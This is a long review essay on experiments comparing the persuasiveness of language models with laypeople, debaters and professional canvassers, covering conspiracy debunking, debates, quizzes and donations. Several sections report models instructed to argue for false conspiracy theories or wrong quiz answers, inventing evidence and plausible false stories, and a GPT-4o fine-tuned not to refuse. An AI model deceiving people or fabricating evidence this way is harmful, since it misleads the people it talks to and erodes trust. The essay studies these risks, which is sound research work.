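In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote the replies in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no significant difference. The effect should have been smaller among people who thought they were talking to a human if it depended on a machine being easier to back down in front of, or seeming to have no side. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

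In a later experiment, the chatbot was more persuasive when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with them. Compared with a control conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew their partner was an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The analysis excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group. Participants who thought they were talking to a human also rated their partner as more neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that a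 chatbot loses some of its influence when people regard it as partisan. Reputation evidently matters to some degree, but these experiments give no reason to think that the chatbots succeed because people defer to machines.

If chatbots change minds through counter-evidence, they should struggle when little of it is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants discussed their theory about the shooting with a model, some read a list of the available facts, and some had an unrelated conversation. Compared with the unrelated conversation, discussing the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after the Kirk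 shooting, roughly half the 2024 effects.

The conversations also beat the list of facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. This is the best sign in any of these experiments that the model does more than deliver information, although a conversation also holds people's attention for longer than a list.

After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model used fewer arguments from evidence than in earlier conversations about classic conspiracy theories. Its replies more often included advice to be cautious while facts were scarce, questions about what would change people's minds, and referrals to reliable sources. It is hard to tell whether this change helped, because after the Kirk shooting, when more facts were available, the model's arguments were much like those it uses about old theories and the effect was about the same size.

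### Does the model need the truth on its side?

In all these experiments the model nearly always argued for true conclusions, which takes less skill than arguing for false ones. A few participants in the 2024 experiments had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. Their belief did not fall significantly, but they were 1.2% of cases, too few to support a firm conclusion.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only belief ratings between 25 and 75. A model then argued for the theory with half of the participants and against it with the rest. In all but one experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first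 three experiments as false. The experiments had no control conversation, so the results are changes in belief from before to after, not persuasive effects in the strict sense. However, control groups in earlier experiments of this kind had hardly changed their beliefs.

In one experiment, researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained not to refuse harmful requests. This version raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions and complied just as readily. The table shows the results when each model was told to promote the theory. "False claims" are those that scored below 40 out of 100 in the automated check.

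| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained not to refuse | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

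When told to argue against the theory, all the models except GPT-5.2 lowered belief in it by 11 to 25 points. GPT-5.2 lowered belief under either instruction, because it usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it.

A model can therefore persuade people of false claims. It seems to need material that looks like evidence, which most listeners cannot check during a conversation. In the experiment with the version of GPT-4o that did not refuse, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, and more of the information in the arguments for them was new to people.

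Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds but left the effect of arguing against one about the same. Part of the loss came from conversations in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory at all, where belief fell by 14 points. In many of these, it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did try to promote the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect. It could do so by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, a practice known as paltering. Models that lied more were not reliably more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but raised belief by less.

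Truth still had some advantages. In the experiment with the model that did not refuse, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The experiment with the four newest models also asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour raised it by at most 9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

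The false beliefs were also easy to undo, at least straight away. After the main conversation, a new chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the model that did not refuse, this left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers had already warned participants that the first chatbot might have lied to them, and a person who met such a chatbot outside a study would get no warning.

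These participants were undecided, so the experiments are not the exact reverse of the 2024 study. They show that a model can move an undecided person towards a false belief. Persuading a confident sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory could be much harder.

### How much practice had the model had?

GPT-4 Turbo began each of the 2024 conversations with a goal and an account of what the participant believed and why. Like the chatbots in the debaters' contest, it had no results from earlier attempts. But it had gone through post-training, so the experiments cannot show how much it learned from text and how much from people's feedback.

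Debunking is well suited to learning from text. People have published rebuttals of the best-known conspiracy theories for decades, and a model that has read them already has what mattered most in *Just the facts*. It then has to find the rebuttal that fits a particular person's reasons. The person has just written those reasons down, so the model does not have to guess at a hidden motive. The conversation lasts three rounds, which leaves little time for errors to build up.

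The experiments after the two shootings are harder to explain as recall. No model can have trained on text about an event that happened a few days earlier, so the models had to get any facts about it at the time of use. They still reduced belief, though by less. They may well have learned from text how people handle rumours in general, but they had to apply it to a case nobody had yet written up.

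It is less certain that newer models have had no practice. Costello and colleagues published their conversations online, along with the belief ratings from before and after. A later model may have trained on this data and so learned from a record of which arguments had worked, although another model had made those arguments.

None of these experiments included a human persuader. Boissin and colleagues expect that a human expert who presented the same facts as calmly would do equally well, but they doubt that many people could assemble so much information. The 2024 experiments show that a chatbot can weaken a firmly held belief by 12 to 17 points in under ten minutes, but not whether it does this better than a person would.

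## Do models persuade better than ordinary people?

To test whether a chatbot persuades better than a person, researchers must give both the same topic, time limit and kind of listener. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, with 900 Americans recruited online for timed debates. Each person took part only once, so the human debaters were amateurs at their first attempt. GPT-4 worked from a prompt and, as far as outsiders know, had no results from earlier debates to learn from. Apparently, then, neither side had practised the task, although the people had spent their lives arguing with relatives and colleagues.

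### A timed debate

Participants rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The platform then randomly assigned them a side to argue. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again, and Salvi and colleagues measured how far each person had moved towards the opponent's side.

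The researchers varied three things. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation), while others received none. The topic was one on which people's opinions tended to be weak, moderate or strong. Each of the twelve combinations had 50 debates.

GPT-4 with the personal facts did best. Compared with a human opponent who had no such facts, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so this doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human finish at 4 or 5 on the scale, where higher scores mean more agreement with the opponent. The odds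 are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 1.812 gives 1.21, which is a probability of about 55%, or 15 more people in every hundred.

The paper's headline figure of 64.4% is the same estimate in another form, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It is how often GPT-4 with personal facts was the more persuasive opponent, excluding pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

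Without the personal facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%. That increase would correspond to 55% of the unequal pairs, and could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did not clearly benefit from the facts, perhaps because they had limited time to read and use them.

In PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, one of the researchers gave an example of how GPT-4 used the facts. When debating universal basic income, it presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, have since withdrawn the claim that the facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, because the correct *P* value is 0.07 rather than the published 0.04. Much larger experiments have found that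 personal data adds less than one percentage point, so the 64.4% is probably due more to GPT-4's general ability, or to luck, than to the six facts.

In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, the debates tended to backfire, moving participants further towards the side they themselves had argued for. People who have to defend a position often persuade themselves of it, so an opponent's success depended in good part on not provoking that reaction.

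Length cannot explain GPT-4's success, because the prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage and the human debaters wrote more than it did. GPT-4's arguments were more analytical and harder to read, while people told more stories and appealed more to trust and common ground.

The human persuaders had two disadvantages. Many had to argue for something they did not believe, and they were paid the same whether they persuaded anyone or not. Salvi and colleagues checked the first by keeping only those who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal facts was still more persuasive, though the interval for its advantage in odds ran from 6% to 367%.

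### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed the second handicap by offering bonuses for success. They divided 1,242 Americans into quiz takers and persuaders. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers each received a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

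Some quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader, human or AI, to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might or might not help.

A third of the questions were ordinary trivia. Others offered a real answer and an invented one, such as New Zealand and "New Tasmania" for the country southeast of Australia. The rest were short-term forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise over the next two weeks. These had no answer to look up, so the persuaders received the recent trend instead.

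| Persuader | Argued for | Answers that followed the persuader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

Overall, people followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. These rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of persuasion. Compared with people working alone, those Claude tried to persuade scored 12.2 points higher when it argued for right answers and 15.1 points lower when it argued for wrong ones. With human persuaders, the difference was 7.8 points in each direction.

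Claude's lead over human persuaders in compliance was much larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5). This difference may be due more to the quiz than to a talent for lying, since people already followed human persuaders to the right answer 85% of the time, which left little room to do better. Yet when Liu and colleagues dropped the twelve easiest questions, the lead for right answers shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the lead for wrong answers remained.

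In a second experiment, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took it alone. Questions about money and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek was more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers accepted 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders. For right answers the rates were 91.9% and 89.8%, a difference that could be chance. The human rates come from the first experiment, and the comparisons cover only the two kinds of question that both quizzes had. The evidence is therefore weaker for DeepSeek than for Claude, but it suggests that a model's advantage over ordinary people depends on which model it is.

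The models' advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, nearly all of it when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers seem to have noticed that it was misleading them. After Claude argued for a wrong answer while they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Claude could see all the earlier chats and could in principle have adjusted to a listener who had stopped trusting it, but its lead kept shrinking. Ten questions is a short interaction, and a test with only one would have made Claude look considerably more persuasive.

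### Is it conviction?

Liu and colleagues think that Claude won partly because it expressed more conviction. They counted maximizers, words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Claude used more of them than people did, and listeners complied more with persuaders who used more of them. They estimate that this difference accounts for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead. People hedged more than Claude did, with words like "maybe" and "probably", but hedging did not predict whether listeners complied.

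This is weak evidence for a theory of persuasion. Nobody varied the wording at random, so the confident words may accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, yet was less persuasive. The count also covers only eight words and omits "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the sample conversations.

Those conversations suggest another explanation, which is that someone who knows more can tell a more plausible lie. One question was whether Darwin made his voyage on the *Beagle*, and the persuaders had to get people to answer no. A human persuader claimed that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude claimed that it was HMS *Endeavour*, that people confuse the two because Darwin wrote about beagles, and that it remembered this from a history of science class. The *Endeavour* was a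 real ship, Captain Cook's, and the story about the confusion answers an obvious objection in advance. One would expect a model to get this kind of advantage from text, and a count of emphatic words would not detect it.

Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues found that length predicted compliance on its own, but not clearly once they accounted for the other features. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes another set of conversations, in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The researcher behind that experiment attributes much of GPT-4's persuasiveness to concrete help, such as naming particular vegan brands or universities. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, which is closer to what most people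 would call social skill.

### Why did the pooled result come out at zero?

In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the seven studies they found that compared models directly with people and reported enough statistics to use. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded twelve comparisons. They include both contests above, though the quiz appears in an earlier version by Schoenegger and colleagues. The researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the model and the people in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), so the models were on average about as persuasive as people.

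An average of zero can hide the fact that some models persuade better than people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven comparisons of old models each give −0.05 and five of newer models each give +0.12. The plain average is 0.02, though none of the comparisons came out near zero. The real results did differ a great deal. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between them reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is due to chance.

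Many of the studies in the meta-analysis were already dated when it appeared. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message with no conversation. Almost half of the participants came from two experiments that compared Claude 3.7 with real campaign advertising, so none of these participants argued with a person. The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, a year before Hackenburg and colleagues reported that chatbots had beaten laypeople as well as experts. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the average started below zero, in favour of people, and rose to slightly above it. They caution that later studies also used more conversation, so the rise may not be due to better models.

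No single feature of a study (the model, the format or the subject) significantly affected how persuasive models were relative to people, but together these features accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. With the other features held constant, models' performance relative to people was 0.49 standard deviations lower with a single message than in a conversation, and 0.22 lower on politics than on health.

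Those numbers are weak evidence. The twelve comparisons contain only seven different combinations of model, format and subject, and the formula has six coefficients to fit to them, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The formula also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that they may have overfitted the data. The difference between messages and conversations is still plausible, because conversations also worked better than a list of facts after the Trump and Kirk shootings.

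Studies of single messages tend to find that models and people are about equally persuasive. In three surveys by Robb Willer's team, described in Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, people read arguments for policies such as a carbon tax or a ban on smoking in public, without knowing who or what had written them. Messages by people and by AI had about the same small effect. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), an experiment with 4,955 people, found that messages by a newer model, GPT-4, rivalled those of persuasion experts and did better on some issues.

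A short message may be too limited a test of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, suggest that larger models could have persuasive abilities that 200-word messages do not bring out. The writer of a single message cannot answer the reader's objections, and a human writer has time to think of the best arguments and look up the facts. In a live conversation, the person has to do both within a minute or two, so the model's speed becomes an advantage.

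### How much is the listener's doing?

Listeners also take part in a conversation, and they may behave differently towards an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of whatever the person thought.

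People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see an AI's opinion as fixed, so they get no satisfaction from trying to change it. Since arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, those who don't bother to argue are easier to persuade.

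The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and also when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they received a message they could not answer. These results fit the explanation well. They also indicate that comparisons with human persuaders could be skewed when the conversation is about a matter of opinion and the listener can tell which partner is the AI and has no particular reason to argue. Contests over policy opinions meet these conditions whenever chatbots are easy to recognise. Part of the model's lead in such a contest could come from the AI label rather than from skill.

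The effect in Tomaino's experiments is less of a concern in the debates with GPT-4. About three-quarters of GPT-4's opponents recognised it as an AI, but Salvi and colleagues had told everyone to be as persuasive as possible, and that goal weakened the effect in Tomaino's experiments. However, people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to give way to a machine, or guessed that such good arguments came from one. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for what people believed about their opponent, the advantage in odds for GPT-4 with personal facts fell only from 81% to 70%.

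In the quiz, people's belief that they were chatting with an AI probably doesn't explain Claude's lead of 7.6 percentage points. Of those who chatted with Claude, 91% identified it as an AI, but 51% of those who chatted with a person also thought they had an AI, a difference of only 40 points. To produce the whole lead, that belief would have to raise compliance by about 19 points. Among the people with human persuaders, those who believed they had an AI were no more compliant than the rest.

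An AI label can matter even for single messages, which people can't argue with, though Willer's readers did not know the source. In experiments by Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala, which Stanford also describes, everyone read the same message opposing their own view of a policy. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to it and more willing to share it. They saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These experiments measured openness more than changed opinions, so they need not conflict with Tomaino's result for one-way messages.

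The label does not always help the AI. It made no difference in the conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues, and it made the chatbot less persuasive in the one by Ballot and colleagues. Most people have little at stake in when to exercise and may readily accept a chatbot's answer, whereas someone who suspects a cover-up may also distrust the chatbot.

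## Do models persuade better than people with years of practice?

The people who debated GPT-4 or competed with Claude in the quiz were amateurs, so a model could beat them without being especially persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against tougher opponents, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Their paper, first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and revised in November, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The six models tested were ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI.

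Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The debaters chose the positions by vote, favouring those they thought they could argue best, and the other human persuaders had to use the same list. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

### What experience was worth

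The table shows each human group's persuasive effect and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Practice and preparation | Pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 conversations in the tournament, 4 days' notice of the topics | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
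| 56 elite debaters | Average of 8.9 years in competitions, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations, 7 days' notice | £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Both groups earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI.

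These results give little support to the idea that repetition alone makes people persuasive. The canvassers had held thousands of conversations in their jobs but did no better than online workers who had held about thirteen. The comparison is rough because the groups also differed in pay and preparation. Still, choosing people with a knack for the task seems to have worked as well as years of experience in a related job.

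Canvassing is only related to this task. Canvassers normally speak to people in person and ask them for money, so some of what they know must be useless for typing to a stranger about the Parthenon Marbles. Competitive debating is also spoken, but it rewards people for assembling facts about policy, and the debaters did best of the four groups.

An average could hide a few people who were as good as the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which is sensible when a person has only about 8 to 25 conversations but also hides real outliers. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about sixteen, so the three are not good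 evidence that anyone could match the AI.

The AI's lead was larger with people who disagreed more at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th, who had less room to move toward agreement. It was also somewhat larger with people who knew less about the issue, which makes sense if the AI persuades people by giving them information.

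### What coaching changed

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the second experiment and trained with a coaching tool. They could use it to talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each persuadee's opinion had changed, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued about the same policies again for the same prizes.

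The debaters began to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more claims that could be fact-checked. But their persuasive effect increased by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

Board games had given some reason to expect more, since human players have improved by studying programs that beat them. One difference is that a game has a clear winner, while a change in one persuadee's rating is a very noisy sign of how well someone argued. Suppose, to invent a figure, that these changes have a standard deviation of 20 points across persuadees. If a debater tries a new opening in ten conversations and the old one in ten others, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 9 points. The debater couldn't detect an opening that added 2 or 3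 points. One person could hold conversations for years and still learn little from this kind of feedback.

Eight hours is also very little practice compared with nine years of debating, so the result doesn't show that feedback is useless to human persuaders. But the result makes it unlikely that the debaters were losing because of a simple trick they could copy once they had seen it.

### What happens at human speed?

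The debaters could not match the AI's throughput (how much text it produced, and how fast) by reading its messages. Before coaching, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. If each side sends six messages, the persuadee gets roughly 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from the debater.

To find out how much it mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to keep to the debaters' pace. The software held back each reply for about 92 seconds, and the prompt set a target length. Models follow such targets only loosely, so the team reset the target every day. If *E* is the average length wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already finished, the next target is

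(*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*).

If *E* is 51 words and a model averages 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest is 45, to bring the overall average back to 51.

At this pace, the AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI without limits did 4.2 points better than the slowed version.

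Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput matters because it lets a persuader present more facts. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. It averaged about 37 for the AI and fell to about 12 when the AI had to be brief and slow. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The persuadees' ratings are also consistent with this explanation. Under the same limits, the AI's scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable fell by about half as much.

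The tie implies that the AI was about as good as a coached champion, message for message, and that its lead came from writing far more text. This is impressive for a program that had no practice at persuasion, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. The tie also rules out the idea that the models had discovered a way of arguing that experts lack, because such a method should have given them an advantage in short messages too.

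The debaters may even have been more persuasive per claim than the AI. Their 54% increase, or 1.6 claims, took them from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and used slightly fewer words per message than the coached debaters, but it was only about as persuasive as they were. In a regression that included the slowed AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI at the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The number of claims therefore doesn't fully explain the debaters' persuasiveness. The rest could come from their choice of which fact to use, or from the rapport that people usually mean by social skill.

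The experiment changed reply length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each mattered. Persuadees also rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like when its replies were short and slow. Tomaino found that people argue back less against a machine, so if these replies made the AI harder to recognise, some persuadees may have argued back more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask people what they thought their partner was, so part of the 4.2 points might be due to this resistance rather than to missing facts.

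### How much practice lay behind each side?

These results don't clearly show that an AI without practice beat people who had a great deal of it, because most of the human practice lacked the feedback that sceptics consider essential, on whether the persuasion worked. The debaters had five practice conversations to get used to the chat platform, but they didn't learn how persuasive they had been. The tournament winners learned only whether they had reached the next round.

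Outside the experiments, a debater hears from judges who won and a fundraiser knows who gave money, but neither learns how a stranger's private opinion changed on a scale from 0 to 100. The contest therefore compared a model that probably had no practice at this task with experts who had a lot of practice at similar tasks but hardly any at this one.

The AI, meanwhile, had help from other people's trials. The information strategy in its prompt had performed best in a 2025 experiment on tens of thousands of people. The researchers learned this from the experiment and put it in the prompt, though no model learned anything from the experiment itself. Testing on that scale also avoids the problem of noisy feedback. With 1,000 conversations for each strategy instead of ten, the standard error in the invented example falls from 9 points to 0.9, so small differences can be detected.

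A separate paper gives a rough idea of how much this help mattered. In the first of two experiments on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the information strategy and others a prompt picked at random from a pool of 200. Support for the petition under discussion rose by 0.20 standard deviations with the information strategy and by 0.07 with the random prompts. If the same ratio held in the contest with the debaters, an AI with a random prompt would have moved opinions by four or five points, about as much as the random laypeople did.

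A model left to choose its own approach may well do better than one with a random instruction. GPT-4 Turbo used evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories, though it had only a general instruction to persuade them. The coached debaters lost even though they had read the AI's prompt and knew the winning strategy. That strategy seems to work only for a persuader who can recall dozens of relevant facts within seconds, an ability the models did not get from a prompt.

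All six models had also gone through post-training, and adding stronger human opponents does not show how much of their skill came from it.

The contest also took place in text, the medium that suits a language model best. Persuaders and persuadees were strangers who could only type to each other. The platform blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start a reply while they waited for the persuadee's message. A campaign worker who texts with voters can paste in a prepared answer, so the experts were slower here than they might be at work. In a spoken contest, the AI could not have delivered 300 words instantly, because people need time to listen.

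Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better in person, where rapport and standing matter more, and that the AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. They are cautious about the in-person advantage, though, because in other studies video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and careful, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

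### Does the lead extend to what people do?

In the fourth experiment, the human persuaders had a much more familiar task. Eighteen canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK asked people to give to Save the Children. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same request to other people. Each conversation lasted about ten minutes, and afterwards the person being asked could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

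In the November version of the paper, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with a neutral chat, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The June version had 17.2 points for Claude and 6.4 for the canvassers. In both versions Claude was roughly three times as effective. In the June analysis, it persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

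The canvassers' experience fitted this task much better than a debate about the pension age, and they had seen the results of thousands of earlier appeals. This makes the donation experiment the paper's strongest evidence that a model doesn't need practice to beat practised people. But the canvassers had to type, and to ask for pennies that the persuadee had just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions about giving. The experiment also gave the canvassers no chance to use any skill they had at signing people up for regular payments.

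It is unclear why Claude did so well. The researchers prompted it to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy from their earlier work on political action, so it again had help from other people's trials. But the people being persuaded rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging giving that the researchers asked about, including six that the prompt had not mentioned. The largest difference, 15.0 points, was in how much the conversation had helped them plan when and how to act. Claude may have used these techniques unprompted. People who liked a conversation may also have rated it highly on everything.

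Throughput may not explain the lead in donations, because the researchers did not test a slowed version of Claude here. The paper on political action gives another reason for doubt. In its two experiments, models talked to 14,779 British adults about petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. In the first, the kinds of conversation that people felt they learned more from also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15). The AI's lead over the debaters seemed to come from information, which had no visible connection here with getting people to act.

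The second experiment compared eight strategies, including appeals to emotion, asking for a series of small commitments, and helping people plan when and how to sign. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them did best, raising signatures by 23.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue did worst, raising them by 16.2 points. The effects on opinion varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The choice of technique seems to matter much more for changing someone's mind than for getting a signature.

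The claim that effects on attitudes and behaviour are unrelated is uncertain, because the two experiments could easily have missed a moderate connection. The first found a correlation of 0.05 from only fifteen points, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 by the usual approximation. The second found 0.18 from eight points, with an interval of about −0.6 to 0.8. The poor performance of the information strategy is better evidence for the claim, because it rests on a comparison between large groups of people.

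The petition experiments included no human persuader, so they do not show whether a person would have collected fewer signatures. They do show that the result of a contest over opinions does not establish who would be better at changing behaviour. If Claude had been compared with experts only on policies, nobody could have inferred that it would also raise more money. The donation experiment therefore adds evidence that the others do not, and so far it is the only one of the four in which anyone had to give something up.

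The effects on opinion faded for both the AI and the human persuaders. By the follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The team had not preregistered this follow-up. These results suggest that a single conversation, with an AI or a person, mostly produces a temporary change, which would still be enough to influence a petition or a vote the following week.

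### A prediction about self-interest

All this seems to conflict with what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think trained people are close to the limit because the outcome depends heavily on things no persuader can control. In their view, speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess but not in most real tasks.

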